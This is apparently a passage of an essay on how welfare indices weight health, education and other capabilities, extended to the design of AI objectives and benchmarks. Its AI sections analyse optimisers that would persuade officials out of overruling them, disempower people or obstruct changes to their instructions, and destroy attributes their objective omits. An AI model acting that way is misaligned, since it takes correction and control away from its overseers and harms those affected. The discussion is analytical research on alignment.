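Fleurbaey has a good answer to Anand, but it doesn't justify valuing a year of life in Zimbabwe at 51 cents. In Ravallion's example, the same Zimbabweans gain the money and lose the year of life, so giving priority to poor countries changes nothing. Fleurbaey's further proposal would help, because it takes the weights and the shape of the formula from what people themselves say about trading longevity against education and income. Zimbabweans would probably not have accepted 52 cents for a year of life.

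Countries could then have different weights and still be comparable. UNDP could score each country by finding the level at which its people would consider equal scores in health, education and income just as good as their actual ones. The same method gave Hana's life of (8, 4) a value of 6.67.

### Counting deprivations

The HDI uses national averages, so it can't show whether the people with the worst health are also the ones without schooling. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) starts from households instead. UNDP has published it since 2010 with the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, a research centre that the economist Sabina Alkire directs. It uses a method that Alkire developed with James Foster:

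1. Set a deprivation cutoff for each indicator, such as six years of schooling. Anyone below it is deprived in that indicator.
2. Give each indicator a weight, with all the weights adding up to one. A person's deprivation score is the sum of the weights of her deprivations.
3. Set a poverty cutoff. Anyone whose score reaches it is poor.
4. Multiply the share of people who are poor (the incidence) by the average score of the poor (the intensity).

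Suppose 40 of the 100 people in a village are poor, with an average deprivation score of 0.5. The village's index is the incidence of poverty times its intensity, or 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If all 40 then get a decent toilet but remain poor, the intensity and the index both fall, while a plain headcount stays at 40%.

The method needs just a yes or no for each indicator, so it works even when researchers know only the order of the levels. This avoids disputes about how to scale the scores, such as the one over h and h²/100. However, it treats a child just below the nutrition cutoff the same as one who is starving.

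The design that the two organisations adopted in 2018 gives health, education and living standards a third of the weight each. Nutrition and child mortality each have a sixth, as do years of schooling and school attendance. Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and assets each have an eighteenth. The poverty cutoff is one third, and everyone in a household gets the same score.

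A hypothetical family has an underweight son and a daughter who is not in school. They cook with wood and share a toilet with their neighbours. The table shows their score under these weights and under an alternative that gives health half the total weight and the other two dimensions a quarter each.

| Deprivation | 2018 weights | Health counts for half |
|---|---|---|
| Underweight son | 1/6 | 1/4 |
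| Daughter out of school | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| Cooking with wood | 1/18 | 1/24 |
| Shared toilet | 1/18 | 1/24 |
| Total | 44.4% | 45.8% |
| Total once the daughter starts school | 27.8% | 33.3% |

At first, the family is poor under both sets of weights. When the daughter starts school, they stop being poor under the 2018 weights but remain barely poor under the others. Whether a school programme has lifted them out of poverty therefore depends on the weights. Under the 2018 weights, the index also stops counting the son's hunger, because it ignores the deprivations of people who aren't poor. He would still fall short of Nussbaum's thresholds.

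Alkire (2015), in *The Capability Approach and Well-Being Measurement for Public Policy*, treats such weights as value judgements about how much each functioning matters for a particular evaluation, and holds that no functioning has a permanent weight. She quotes Sen's remark that a measure should do justice to a rich idea and also be usable, and that these aims are in tension. Her argument is a good defence of a national index whose weights people in that country have debated, and many governments now build their own versions. It is less convincing for the global index, which applies the same weights in about a hundred countries.

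Alkire and Maria Emma Santos tested the original 2010 version of the Multidimensional Poverty Index by giving each dimension in turn half of the total weight, and most comparisons between countries came out the same way. This supports using the index to compare countries, but it doesn't settle which families are poor. Xinhua, citing the 2026 report, says the number of people in multidimensional poverty has risen for the first time since measurement began in 2010. The weights determine whether people near the cutoff are included in that number.

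### Asking women in Malawi

Few studies have tested different weights on the same people as thoroughly as *Setting the Weights* (Greco 2016), which built a Women's Capabilities Index for a rural district of Malawi. Women there discussed in focus groups what makes a good life, and Greco sorted their answers into six dimensions: physical strength, inner well-being, household well-being, community relations, economic security and happiness. In 2010, interviewers asked 258 women who had recently given birth about these dimensions. Some of the questions, such as whether a woman needs permission to visit a clinic, come closer to capabilities than anything in the HDI.

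Greco combined the dimensions in four ways:

- **Equal weights.**
- **Beans.** The focus groups gave each dimension up to ten beans for its importance.
- **Ranking.** Each woman in the survey put the six dimensions in order, and Greco turned the average ranks into weights.
- **Principal components.** The statistical technique set the weights from the data alone.

The weights from the bean exercise were nearly equal. Rescaled to total 100 per cent, they range from 15.5 per cent for economic security to 17.5 per cent for physical strength. The weights from the ranking differed much more, with 29 per cent for physical strength and 5 per cent for happiness. Principal component analysis gave the highest weights to individual questions, such as whether a woman could cope with a shock or had a bed net.

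| Compared with equal weights | Beans | Ranking | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (Kendall's tau) | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Women who stay in the same fifth of the population | 100% | 73% | 55% |

A tau of 0.70 means that, if there are no ties, the two methods agree on 85 per cent of pairs of women, yet almost half of the women moved to a different fifth. Greco also set a deprivation line at 60 per cent of the median score. Between 10 and 11 per cent of the women fell below it under the first three methods, but fewer than 7 per cent did under principal components, which missed 44 per cent of the women whom equal weights had identified as deprived.

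About 6 per cent of the women were below the line on all four versions and on a separate index of household assets. Most of them couldn't read, and almost 60 per cent had suffered domestic violence. Wolff and de-Shalit would help these women first, since no dispute about weights affects the women's position. But they make up only a little over half of the women the first three methods count as deprived.

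Greco recommends the focus groups, because they come closest to Sen's idea of public discussion, and suggests equal weights as a cheap substitute. The match between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because the women could give ten beans to every dimension, and in some groups they did, so they never had to trade one dimension against another. The ranking exercise forced them to choose, and they put physical strength far ahead of happiness. Greco advises against ranking because the women found it hard to order dimensions that all mattered a great deal. Neither exercise had the women say how much of one dimension would make up for a loss in another, which is what a weight in the index determines.

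### Weights from survey choices

Health economists use ICECAP-A, a questionnaire for adults, to compare treatments and care services. It covers five attributes (stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment), with four levels for each. To find the weights, researchers showed members of the British public imaginary lives, each described by one level of every attribute, and asked for the best and the worst thing about each life. If people often pick "a lot of love, friendship and support" as the best thing, that level of attachment gets a high value.

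This method values each level of a dimension rather than the dimension as a whole, so it estimates the scaling and the weights together. In the British results, moving from the second-lowest level to the second-highest is worth more than moving from the second-highest to the top. Greco's index assumes that every step in a dimension's score is worth the same.

Joanna Coast, one of the developers, used the same technique in an earlier version for older people. Greco reports her argument that it captures values rather than choices, because respondents never have to trade one attribute for another. A critic, Richard Cookson, thinks it is closer to an ordinary survey of preferences than to the capability approach. Cookson seems right in one respect, since the respondents answer alone and never hear anyone else's reasons. The women in Malawi did discuss their weights, but the method used to measure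 those weights was weaker. A study could combine discussion with the stronger method by letting a group talk before each member answers the survey.

In both cases, the average weights then apply to everyone, including people who disagree with them. Both scales also set zero at having no capability, whereas medicine's measures of healthy life years set it at death. An ICECAP-A score alone therefore can't show how the value of improving care for the living compares with the value of saving a life.

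### Off target but useful?

Chamberlain calls indices that always give a full ranking "off-target". On his reading, they miss both Nussbaum's concept and Sen's, because neither allows one kind of capability to make up for another in general. He also calls an index off-target if the people it affects have had no influence on the values in it. He applies the first criticism to an improved version of the HDI and to a measure by Alkire and Foster of how deeply people are deprived. He still accepts such measures as rough guides, for instance to keep an international conversation going.

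This verdict is fair for the formulas but too broad for the rankings they produce. If one country ranks above another under every admissible set of weights, Sen would accept that ranking, even though the index used exact weights to produce it. The index goes wrong only where it ranks pairs that Sen would leave unranked. UNDP could mark those pairs in its tables to show readers which positions depend on the weights.

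The Alkire-Foster method would identify exactly the people who fail Nussbaum's test if a single deprivation made someone poor and the deprivation cutoffs matched her thresholds. It would then need weights only to measure the intensity of their poverty, not to identify them. With a poverty cutoff of one third, the method does not count people such as the underweight boy as poor.

An index's usefulness also depends on what it is used for. An HDI with poor trade-offs can still draw attention away from national product, which was Haq's purpose. But it would be reckless to use the same formula to decide whether a country should close its clinics. Chamberlain's tolerance of rough measures is reasonable as long as people don't start using them for something else.

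### Dashboards and what the UN now recommends

A dashboard shows each dimension separately, without a total. It suits Nussbaum's list of ten separate capabilities and gives a health ministry more information than the HDI does. It is nearly useless for ranking countries, though, because one country will rarely match or beat another on every indicator in a long list. With 31 unrelated indicators, the chance of this for a random pair is about one in a billion. The chance is higher for real indicators, which are related, but a minister can still usually find one that has improved and emphasize that one.

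The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators in May 2026, including healthy life expectancy, loneliness, the homicide rate and the wealth of the richest 1 per cent. Close to half come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect the data for them. The group wants governments to set up national versions by 2027, adapted to their own priorities. One indicator is the multidimensional poverty index, so even this dashboard contains some weights.

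The group also wants a small number of headline figures alongside the dashboard, for a similar reason to Haq's, but after long discussions its members couldn't agree on any. They describe two possibilities. One adjusts household income per head up or down according to how unequal a country is. The other then lowers the result when health, the environment or another dimension falls below a benchmark such as the median. The size of each reduction would reflect people's own preferences, much as in the equivalent income measure of Fleurbaey, who advised the group. The group says usable estimates of these preferences exist for life expectancy but not yet for several other dimensions, and it suggests a scientific committee to continue the work. It calls the HDI's equal weights transparent but "essentially arbitrary".

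UNDP has kept the HDI and added new indices alongside it. The 2026 report introduces a Nature Relationship Index, which scores 152 countries and territories on six indicators, such as access to open space in cities and habitat conservation. UNDP's *The Nature Relationship Index* describes it as a complement to the HDI. Countries with low human development average 0.62 on the index and those with very high human development average 0.61, while the two groups in between average 0.57 and 0.55.

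Because UNDP keeps the two indices separate, it doesn't have to decide how much protected habitat makes up for a year of life, but it also cannot rank every country against every other. UNDP finds little statistical association between the indices. If they were completely unrelated, one country would score higher than the other on both indices in only about half of all pairs, and dominance could not rank the rest. Each index still assigns weights to its own components, and a government that wants to drain a wetland to build a hospital will still have to weigh the wetland against the hospital itself.

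## What the dispute means for a machine's objective

A government that used a machine to plan the wetland and the hospital would have to specify its goal. Engineers usually do this with an objective, a function that gives every outcome one number, and the machine looks for the actions with the highest expected number. In reinforcement learning, the machine receives numbers called rewards as it acts and learns by trial and error to maximise their sum. Either way, the machine uses an index that ranks every pair of outcomes, including the pairs that Sen would leave unranked.

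### What a reward function assumes

Research on reinforcement learning often takes the reward hypothesis for granted. Richard Sutton put it forward, and it holds that maximising a sum of rewards can capture any goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal has to be like for this to be true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. A reward function can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

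- **Completeness.** Every pair is either ranked or tied.
- **Transitivity.** The ranking is consistent, as every ordering must be.
- **Independence.** X is at least as good as Y exactly when a gamble between X and Z is at least as good as the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- **Continuity.** If Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- **Temporal indifference.** Putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that experience.

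Suppose a council compares life A, which scores 90 for health, 40 for education and 50 for affiliation, with life B, which scores 60, 70 and 60. If the council is indifferent between them, it still satisfies completeness, because indifference counts as a tie. But if it neither ranks one above the other nor calls them equal, it violates completeness, and a reward function can't express its goals.

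In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude that reward functions can encode only goals that reject both incomparability and incommensurability. Rejecting incomparability follows directly from completeness. It's less clear that rejecting incommensurability does, since the reward values may just record a ranking that someone reached without any common unit.

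An objective also determines how much risk a machine takes. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A scores 67, B scores 63 and life C, at (50, 35, 45), scores 44.5. A machine that maximises the expected score will treat B for certain as being as good as a gamble with about an 82 per cent chance of A and an 18 per cent chance of C, though the panel that chose the weights may never have thought about gambles.

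A machine has to choose something, but it doesn't need a complete ranking to do so. It can pick a maximal option, which commits it only to the claim that nothing available is better. Maximising an index commits it to more. Suppose a machine maximises the plain average, which is 63.3 for B and 60 for A. If an official overrules it and builds the clinic that leads to A, the result counts as a loss of 3.3 points, and talking her out of it would count as an improvement.

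### Keeping several functions

An objective can be mathematically exact without being a single number. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, dropped completeness, kept transitivity and independence, and strengthened continuity slightly. They proved that preferences between gambles meet these conditions exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that

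p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every function u in U.

Here p and q are gambles, and E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p. The functions must be continuous and the possible outcomes must form a compact set, as lives with scores from 0 to 100 do.

This extends Sen's intersection approach to cases involving risk. The functions don't have to be weighted sums, so a panel that can't agree whether to add or multiply scores could put both an average and a geometric mean in the set.

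Suppose a council gives health a weight between 0.3 and 0.6 and education a weight between 0.2 and 0.35, with the rest going to affiliation. It can build a clinic, which has a 90 per cent chance of giving residents life A, or a school, which has a 90 per cent chance of giving them life B. A less reliable builder would have a 70 per cent chance of finishing the school. If a project fails, or the council does nothing, residents have life C. The table shows the expected scores for the four combinations of the lowest and highest health and education weights.

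| Option | Health 0.3, education 0.2 | Health 0.3, education 0.35 | Health 0.6, education 0.2 | Health 0.6, education 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 58.5 | 57.0 | 69.4 | 67.9 |
| School | 60.3 | 61.5 | 60.4 | 61.6 |
| School, less reliable builder | 56.8 | 57.4 | 57.2 | 57.8 |
| Nothing | 44.5 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 44.5 |

A machine could then proceed as follows:

1. Calculate each option's expected score under every function.
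2. Discard any option that some alternative beats under every function. The school beats the less reliable builder and doing nothing, so both go.
3. If one option remains, take it.
4. Otherwise, show people which functions favour which of the remaining options and let them choose, or apply a rule that they laid down beforehand.

A machine needs a rule when it makes thousands of decisions a day and nobody can check each one. A lottery would be enough, as it might be for a public body, and the machine should likewise keep a record of the options it did not choose.

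Engineers may want to simplify the objective to a single function. Dubra and colleagues show that, under their conditions, some single function always respects every ranking on which the whole set agrees, and maximising it leads to a maximal option. In the example, the average of the four columns is such a function. It gives the clinic 63.2 and the school 60.9, so the machine would build the clinic. That choice is permissible, but nobody can recover the unranked pairs from the average, and the council would never learn that the school scored higher on two of its four functions.

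### Thresholds as constraints

Nussbaum would first ask whether an option leaves anyone below a threshold. Engineers can write thresholds as constraints, so the machine maximises its objective only among the options that meet them. A single reward function can't always express such constraints, because they can violate independence and continuity, as Bowling and colleagues show.

Lives A and B show how a constraint can violate independence. Suppose the machine maximises expected health among options with an expected education score of at least 50. B meets the constraint and A doesn't, so B ranks higher. But a coin toss between them has an expected education score of 55, which meets the constraint, and an expected health score of 75, which is higher than B's 60. The machine therefore ranks the coin toss above B. Independence forbids this, because if A is worse than B, replacing B with an even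 chance of A or B can't be an improvement.

This constraint is also flawed because it allows the coin toss, which leaves someone with an education score of 40 half the time. A constraint on a population's average would likewise allow half the people to fall short. Nussbaum's thresholds apply to each person, so the machine would need a separate constraint for each person, such as a 99 per cent chance of reaching the threshold. Someone would have to choose that probability, and requiring certainty would rule out nearly every policy, because almost anything a government does carries some risk that somebody will fall short.

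Sometimes no option meets the constraints. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that machines should protect people's power to reach their goals, and it mentions that this problem could arise under a rule that total power must never decrease. With Nussbaum's list, the problem would arise immediately, because every existing country fails her test. A machine that stopped would leave everything as it is, which may be the worst option. If the machine instead minimised the total shortfall, someone would have to say how a missing point of health compares with a missing point of education.

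The machine could rule out some plans by applying dominance to the shortfalls. Suppose plan P leaves 10 people below the health threshold and 30 below the education threshold, plan Q leaves 20 and 15, and plan R leaves 25 and 35. R is worse than both other plans on both thresholds, so the machine can reject it without any weights, and officials have to decide between P and Q. These counts ignore how far below the threshold people are, so a fuller version would also compare the depth of the shortfalls. The machine should also name the groups that the chosen plan leaves below a threshold, so that their claims aren't forgotten.

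Absolute priority is more dangerous when a machine applies it. An official will probably make an exception when the cost is absurd, but a machine will spend the money unless it is instructed not to. A panel could replace the hard constraint with a large but finite penalty in every function. The panel would then have to accept rates of exchange between shortfalls and other goods, though it would need to agree only on a range of rates.

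### Should the machine be unsure?

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that machines shouldn't have completely ordered objectives when they make high-stakes decisions about people, such as how to allocate doctors' time. He starts from population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ordering of populations leads to at least one of six conclusions that most people find hard to accept. One is that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one.

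Some philosophers accept one of these conclusions, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into a machine while people disagree so much about which to accept. He would rather give the machine a partial ordering, or probabilities that one outcome is better than another.

Lists of capabilities don't usually cover who should exist, so Arrhenius's theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Eckersley thinks freedom, knowledge and fairness are likely to conflict in similar ways, but he doesn't prove it. The circle of judgements about Hana and Eli is better evidence for his view, because it concerns health and education and has the same structure as the proofs he relies on.

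Eckersley proves that a partial ordering can't avoid such a circle by leaving only one pair unranked. If three of the four judgements about Hana and Eli stand, transitivity ranks the remaining pair contrary to the fourth, so at least two pairs have to be unranked. A similar limit applies when an assessor assigns probabilities to complete orderings. Every complete ordering violates at least one judgement in a circle of n, so the probabilities of violating each judgement add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/n. With four judgements, the assessor must accept at least a 25 per cent chance of violating a particular one.

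Letting a machine learn its objective from people doesn't solve the problem if it still learns a single number for each outcome. Eckersley notes that when a person says she can't choose between two options, existing systems treat the answer as uninformative or as a sign that the options are about equally good. She may instead be torn between goals that she can't trade off against each other.

Eckersley suggests that a machine facing unranked options might do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better option, treat the options as equal or do research to break the tie. He admits that none of these is ideal. Asking for supervision seems the best default when there is time. Doing nothing seems the worst, as with Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't choose between two identical piles of hay.

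Probabilities can also bring back a complete ordering. Suppose an engineer gives even odds to equal weights and to weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the machine maximises the expected score. It then picks A, by 63.5 to 63.2, without consulting anyone. Under one of Eckersley's decision rules, the machine would instead take the option most likely to be best only if its probability of being best exceeded the runner-up's by some margin, and would otherwise ask. Here the odds are even, so it would ask.

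Eckersley also hopes that uncertainty would make powerful machines safer. He conjectures that a machine that is certain of its open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, and that a machine that is uncertain of its objective won't, unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. The example of the official who overruled the machine and built the clinic makes the first conjecture somewhat plausible. The second seems too hopeful. Money and computing power help with health, education and affiliation, so acquiring more of them may score higher under every function in the set. Anyone who stood in the way would then threaten a wide range of objectives and fall under Eckersley's exception.

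### When the objective leaves something out

If a published index omits play, readers won't notice when people have less of it. A machine that maximises the index may take play away, because whatever it frees up can go towards something that counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this in a mathematical model with the following assumptions:

- People care about several attributes of the world, and their utility rises continuously with each.
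- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- The machine's objective rises with the attributes it includes and ignores at least one.
- The machine keeps going until it has raised its objective as far as it can.

If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it and use the resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

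Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when the harm has no limit. In their main theorem, they show when optimisation will eventually push people below any given level of utility, however low, whichever attributes the objective includes, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens if and only if, for each level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns can meet this condition. They do so if each attribute matters less and less relative to its cost as people get more of it, utility and cost are both sums over the attributes, and the cost of another unit never falls towards zero.

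Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Each is given a score, and utility is the sum of the four. The sum of the squared scores can't exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the system starts with scores of 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The machine first uses spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each without lowering the other scores, which brings the total to 19.5. It then raises them further by reducing diversity and well-being. The total peaks at 20, when all four scores are 5, and falls to 14.1 by the time diversity and well-being reach zero. Someone who checked the total early would have concluded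 that the objective was working well.

The assumption that omitted attributes can fall far enough matters because an incomplete objective is most dangerous when the things it leaves out are already going well. If the system had started with 1 for everything, it would also have ended at 14.1, but that would have been a large improvement on the starting value of 4.

A weighted sum can do similar damage even when the list is complete. Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources to divide, and each unit produces one point of health, education or affiliation. If it maximises a sum with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it puts everything into health and leaves people with no education or affiliation. If it maximises the geometric mean with the same weights, it produces 50 points of health, 30 of education and 20 of affiliation. A weighted sum that ranks existing lives sensibly can therefore be a bad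 objective, because maximising it can lead to lives unlike any the panel considered.

Using a set of functions protects people against a mistaken weight, but not against an item that every function omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies, one of which is for the machine to hold all the omitted attributes fixed. If it does, and its objective gets the trade-offs among the rest right, every gain it makes is a real gain. They admit this is hard to arrange when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.

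The other remedy is to let people change the objective, or switch the machine off, at regular intervals. This isn't enough in the worst case, because a machine could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its objective. The best guarantee would then come from switching it off immediately. The remedy works better if the machine changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and never wastes resources. People can then give it an objective made up of the attributes that currently matter most to them, relative to the resources those attributes require, and revise it as their priorities shift. Each round makes them better off until the leading attributes matter equally.

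People still need weights for this, but only to compare small changes from the lives they have now, which is much easier than ranking every possible life. Weighing small changes also fits Sen's view that priorities depend on circumstances and that discussion reveals items missing from a list. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes a similar case from the economics of contracts. People who write contracts often leave gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate once they know more. Renegotiating with a machine works only if the machine doesn't obstruct people who want to change its instructions.

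Later work proposes that machines maximise less hard. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* says its measure probably misses some aspects of power, and recommends that the machine choose actions at random, with probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's score and β sets how hard the machine maximises. An action that scores one point more than another is twice as likely to be chosen at β = 1 and 1,024 times as likely at β = 10. A low β limits the damage from an omitted attribute, but also makes the machine pass up real improvements more often.

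### Scores for judging a model

A score that people use only to judge a model is less risky than an objective with the same formula, because nothing is acting on the world to maximize the score. This difference disappears if developers keep adjusting the model to raise its score.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests language models with 1,229 questions across seven dimensions, including relationships, character, health and faith. The dimensions come from a measure that researchers at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program developed. Other language models, acting as experts on each dimension, score the open-ended answers. They can also score an answer on any other dimension they treat as relevant, so an answer about money may also get a score for character. The judging models therefore influence which dimensions count.

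Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, report that the benchmark combines its seven dimensions with a geometric mean, to stop a strong result in one from concealing a weak result in another. An ordinary geometric mean gives all seven equal weights. It also lets strong results make up for weak ones more than this purpose suggests. A model that scores 90 in six dimensions and 40 in faith gets about 80 overall, the same as a model that scores 80 in everything. A separate minimum for each dimension would prevent this more effectively.

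It's also debatable whether faith should count as much as health. A developer who wanted a higher total would gain most by improving the weakest dimension, and Ruan and colleagues report that faith and spirituality was among the weaker ones in the first evaluation of 28 models. The benchmark grades answers rather than what happens to the people who receive them, so even a high total wouldn't show that anyone's life had improved.

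In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) propose auditing medical AI without computing a total score. Auditors would ask which conversion factors users need to benefit from a tool, and whether its designers have taken them into account. They discuss an American algorithm that used health care spending as a proxy for health risk and wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Spending reflects need only among people who can get care, so omitting access to care as an attribute had serious consequences.

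Under Ratti and Graves's procedure, developers document how they built the tool, and software flags the passages that involve conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists inside the company then study the results and discuss design changes with the developers. The procedure assigns no weights across capabilities, and Ratti and Graves follow Nussbaum in rejecting trade-offs between them. Their example, a tool that selects diabetes patients for meal deliveries, deals only with health, so it doesn't test that rule. Even there, someone has to balance the benefits against the cost of the programme. Ratti and Graves suggest that a threshold, such as one nutritious meal a day for everyone, could make the problem more manageable.

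### Objectives for directing a machine

Ruan and colleagues go further than evaluation. They define flourishing as a weighted sum of six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. The weights add up to one and represent what they call "societal weighting preferences", but nobody has yet measured those preferences. They then propose that AI systems should maximise

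R = αΠ + βF

where Π is profit, engagement or some other output, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. As AI makes economies richer, β is supposed to approach 1.

Under this formula, a gain in any dimension can offset a loss in any other, and profit can offset losses in all of them. Suppose the six dimensions have equal weights, α equals β, and Π uses the same scale as F. A loss of 10 points in relational well-being lowers F by 1.67 points, and a gain of 1.67 points in profit cancels it out. Raising β increases the profit needed to offset a loss in F, but it doesn't affect trade-offs inside F, so a company could still offset its workers' loneliness by improving their finances.

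Ruan and colleagues see the danger, and their safeguards are much better than their formula. They say an organisation should normally expand its use of an AI system only if no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold, no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss, and the result holds under other reasonable weights. In their hypothetical pilot, a company's output rises by 15 per cent and its errors fall by 12 per cent, but its workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning. The company would have to redesign the system before expanding its use.

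Those safeguards combine something like Nussbaum's thresholds with something like Sen's intersection approach. R doesn't include them, so a machine that maximised R alone could approve the pilot that they reject. The authors say that their measure isn't ready to serve as a reward function, and that communities should help to set the weights and thresholds. It would be better to drop R and build the safeguards into the procedure for choosing.

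Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid lists of capabilities, partly because they are difficult to compile. Their machine is designed to increase people's power to reach whatever goals they might have. For each possible goal, it estimates the probability that a person would succeed if she had that goal. In one version, it squares these probabilities and adds them to get a total, X. Her power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of X. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty has X = 2, or 1 bit. Someone with an even chance of reaching each of four goals has X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits, because squaring favours reliable options.

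This measure of power comes closer to measuring a capability set than the other proposals do. It doesn't depend on what people currently want, so a woman who has given up hope of going to school still gains power when a school opens. But every goal has the same weight, and one goal can fully make up for another. If voting is one goal and each brand of washing powder is another, a new brand could make up for losing the vote. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula, but whoever divides the possible outcomes into goals also sets weights, much as an analyst does by splitting health into two items.

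Heitzig and Potham deliberately limit how far one person's gain can compensate for another's loss. In the simplest version, the machine tries to minimize the sum of 1/X across everyone. If Hana's X falls from 2 to 1, she loses her last bit of power and the sum rises by 0.5. If Eli also starts at 2, no gain of his can cancel this, because his 1/X can never fall by as much as 0.5. But two people's gains together can, since the sum falls by 0.75 if both go from 2 to 8. The formula therefore protects Hana from being outweighed by one person who starts with as much power as she does, but not by several. A threshold of Nussbaum's kind would protect her in both cases.

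In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to actively support flourishing as well as avoid harm, and they leave the choice of goals to users and communities. Their definition contains no weights. They warn against systems that treat well-being as one quantity to maximise instead of "a domain in which persons author their own lives". They also distinguish guidance people have agreed to from goals others impose on them. A user could accept somewhat worse health for more time with her friends, and the system would help her live that way.

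This is an attractive answer to Arneson's complaint about imposing other people's values, at least when the consequences fall mainly on the user. It helps less with shared decisions, such as the council's choice between the clinic and the school, because the council would still need common limits on the weights and a rule for choosing between the remaining options.
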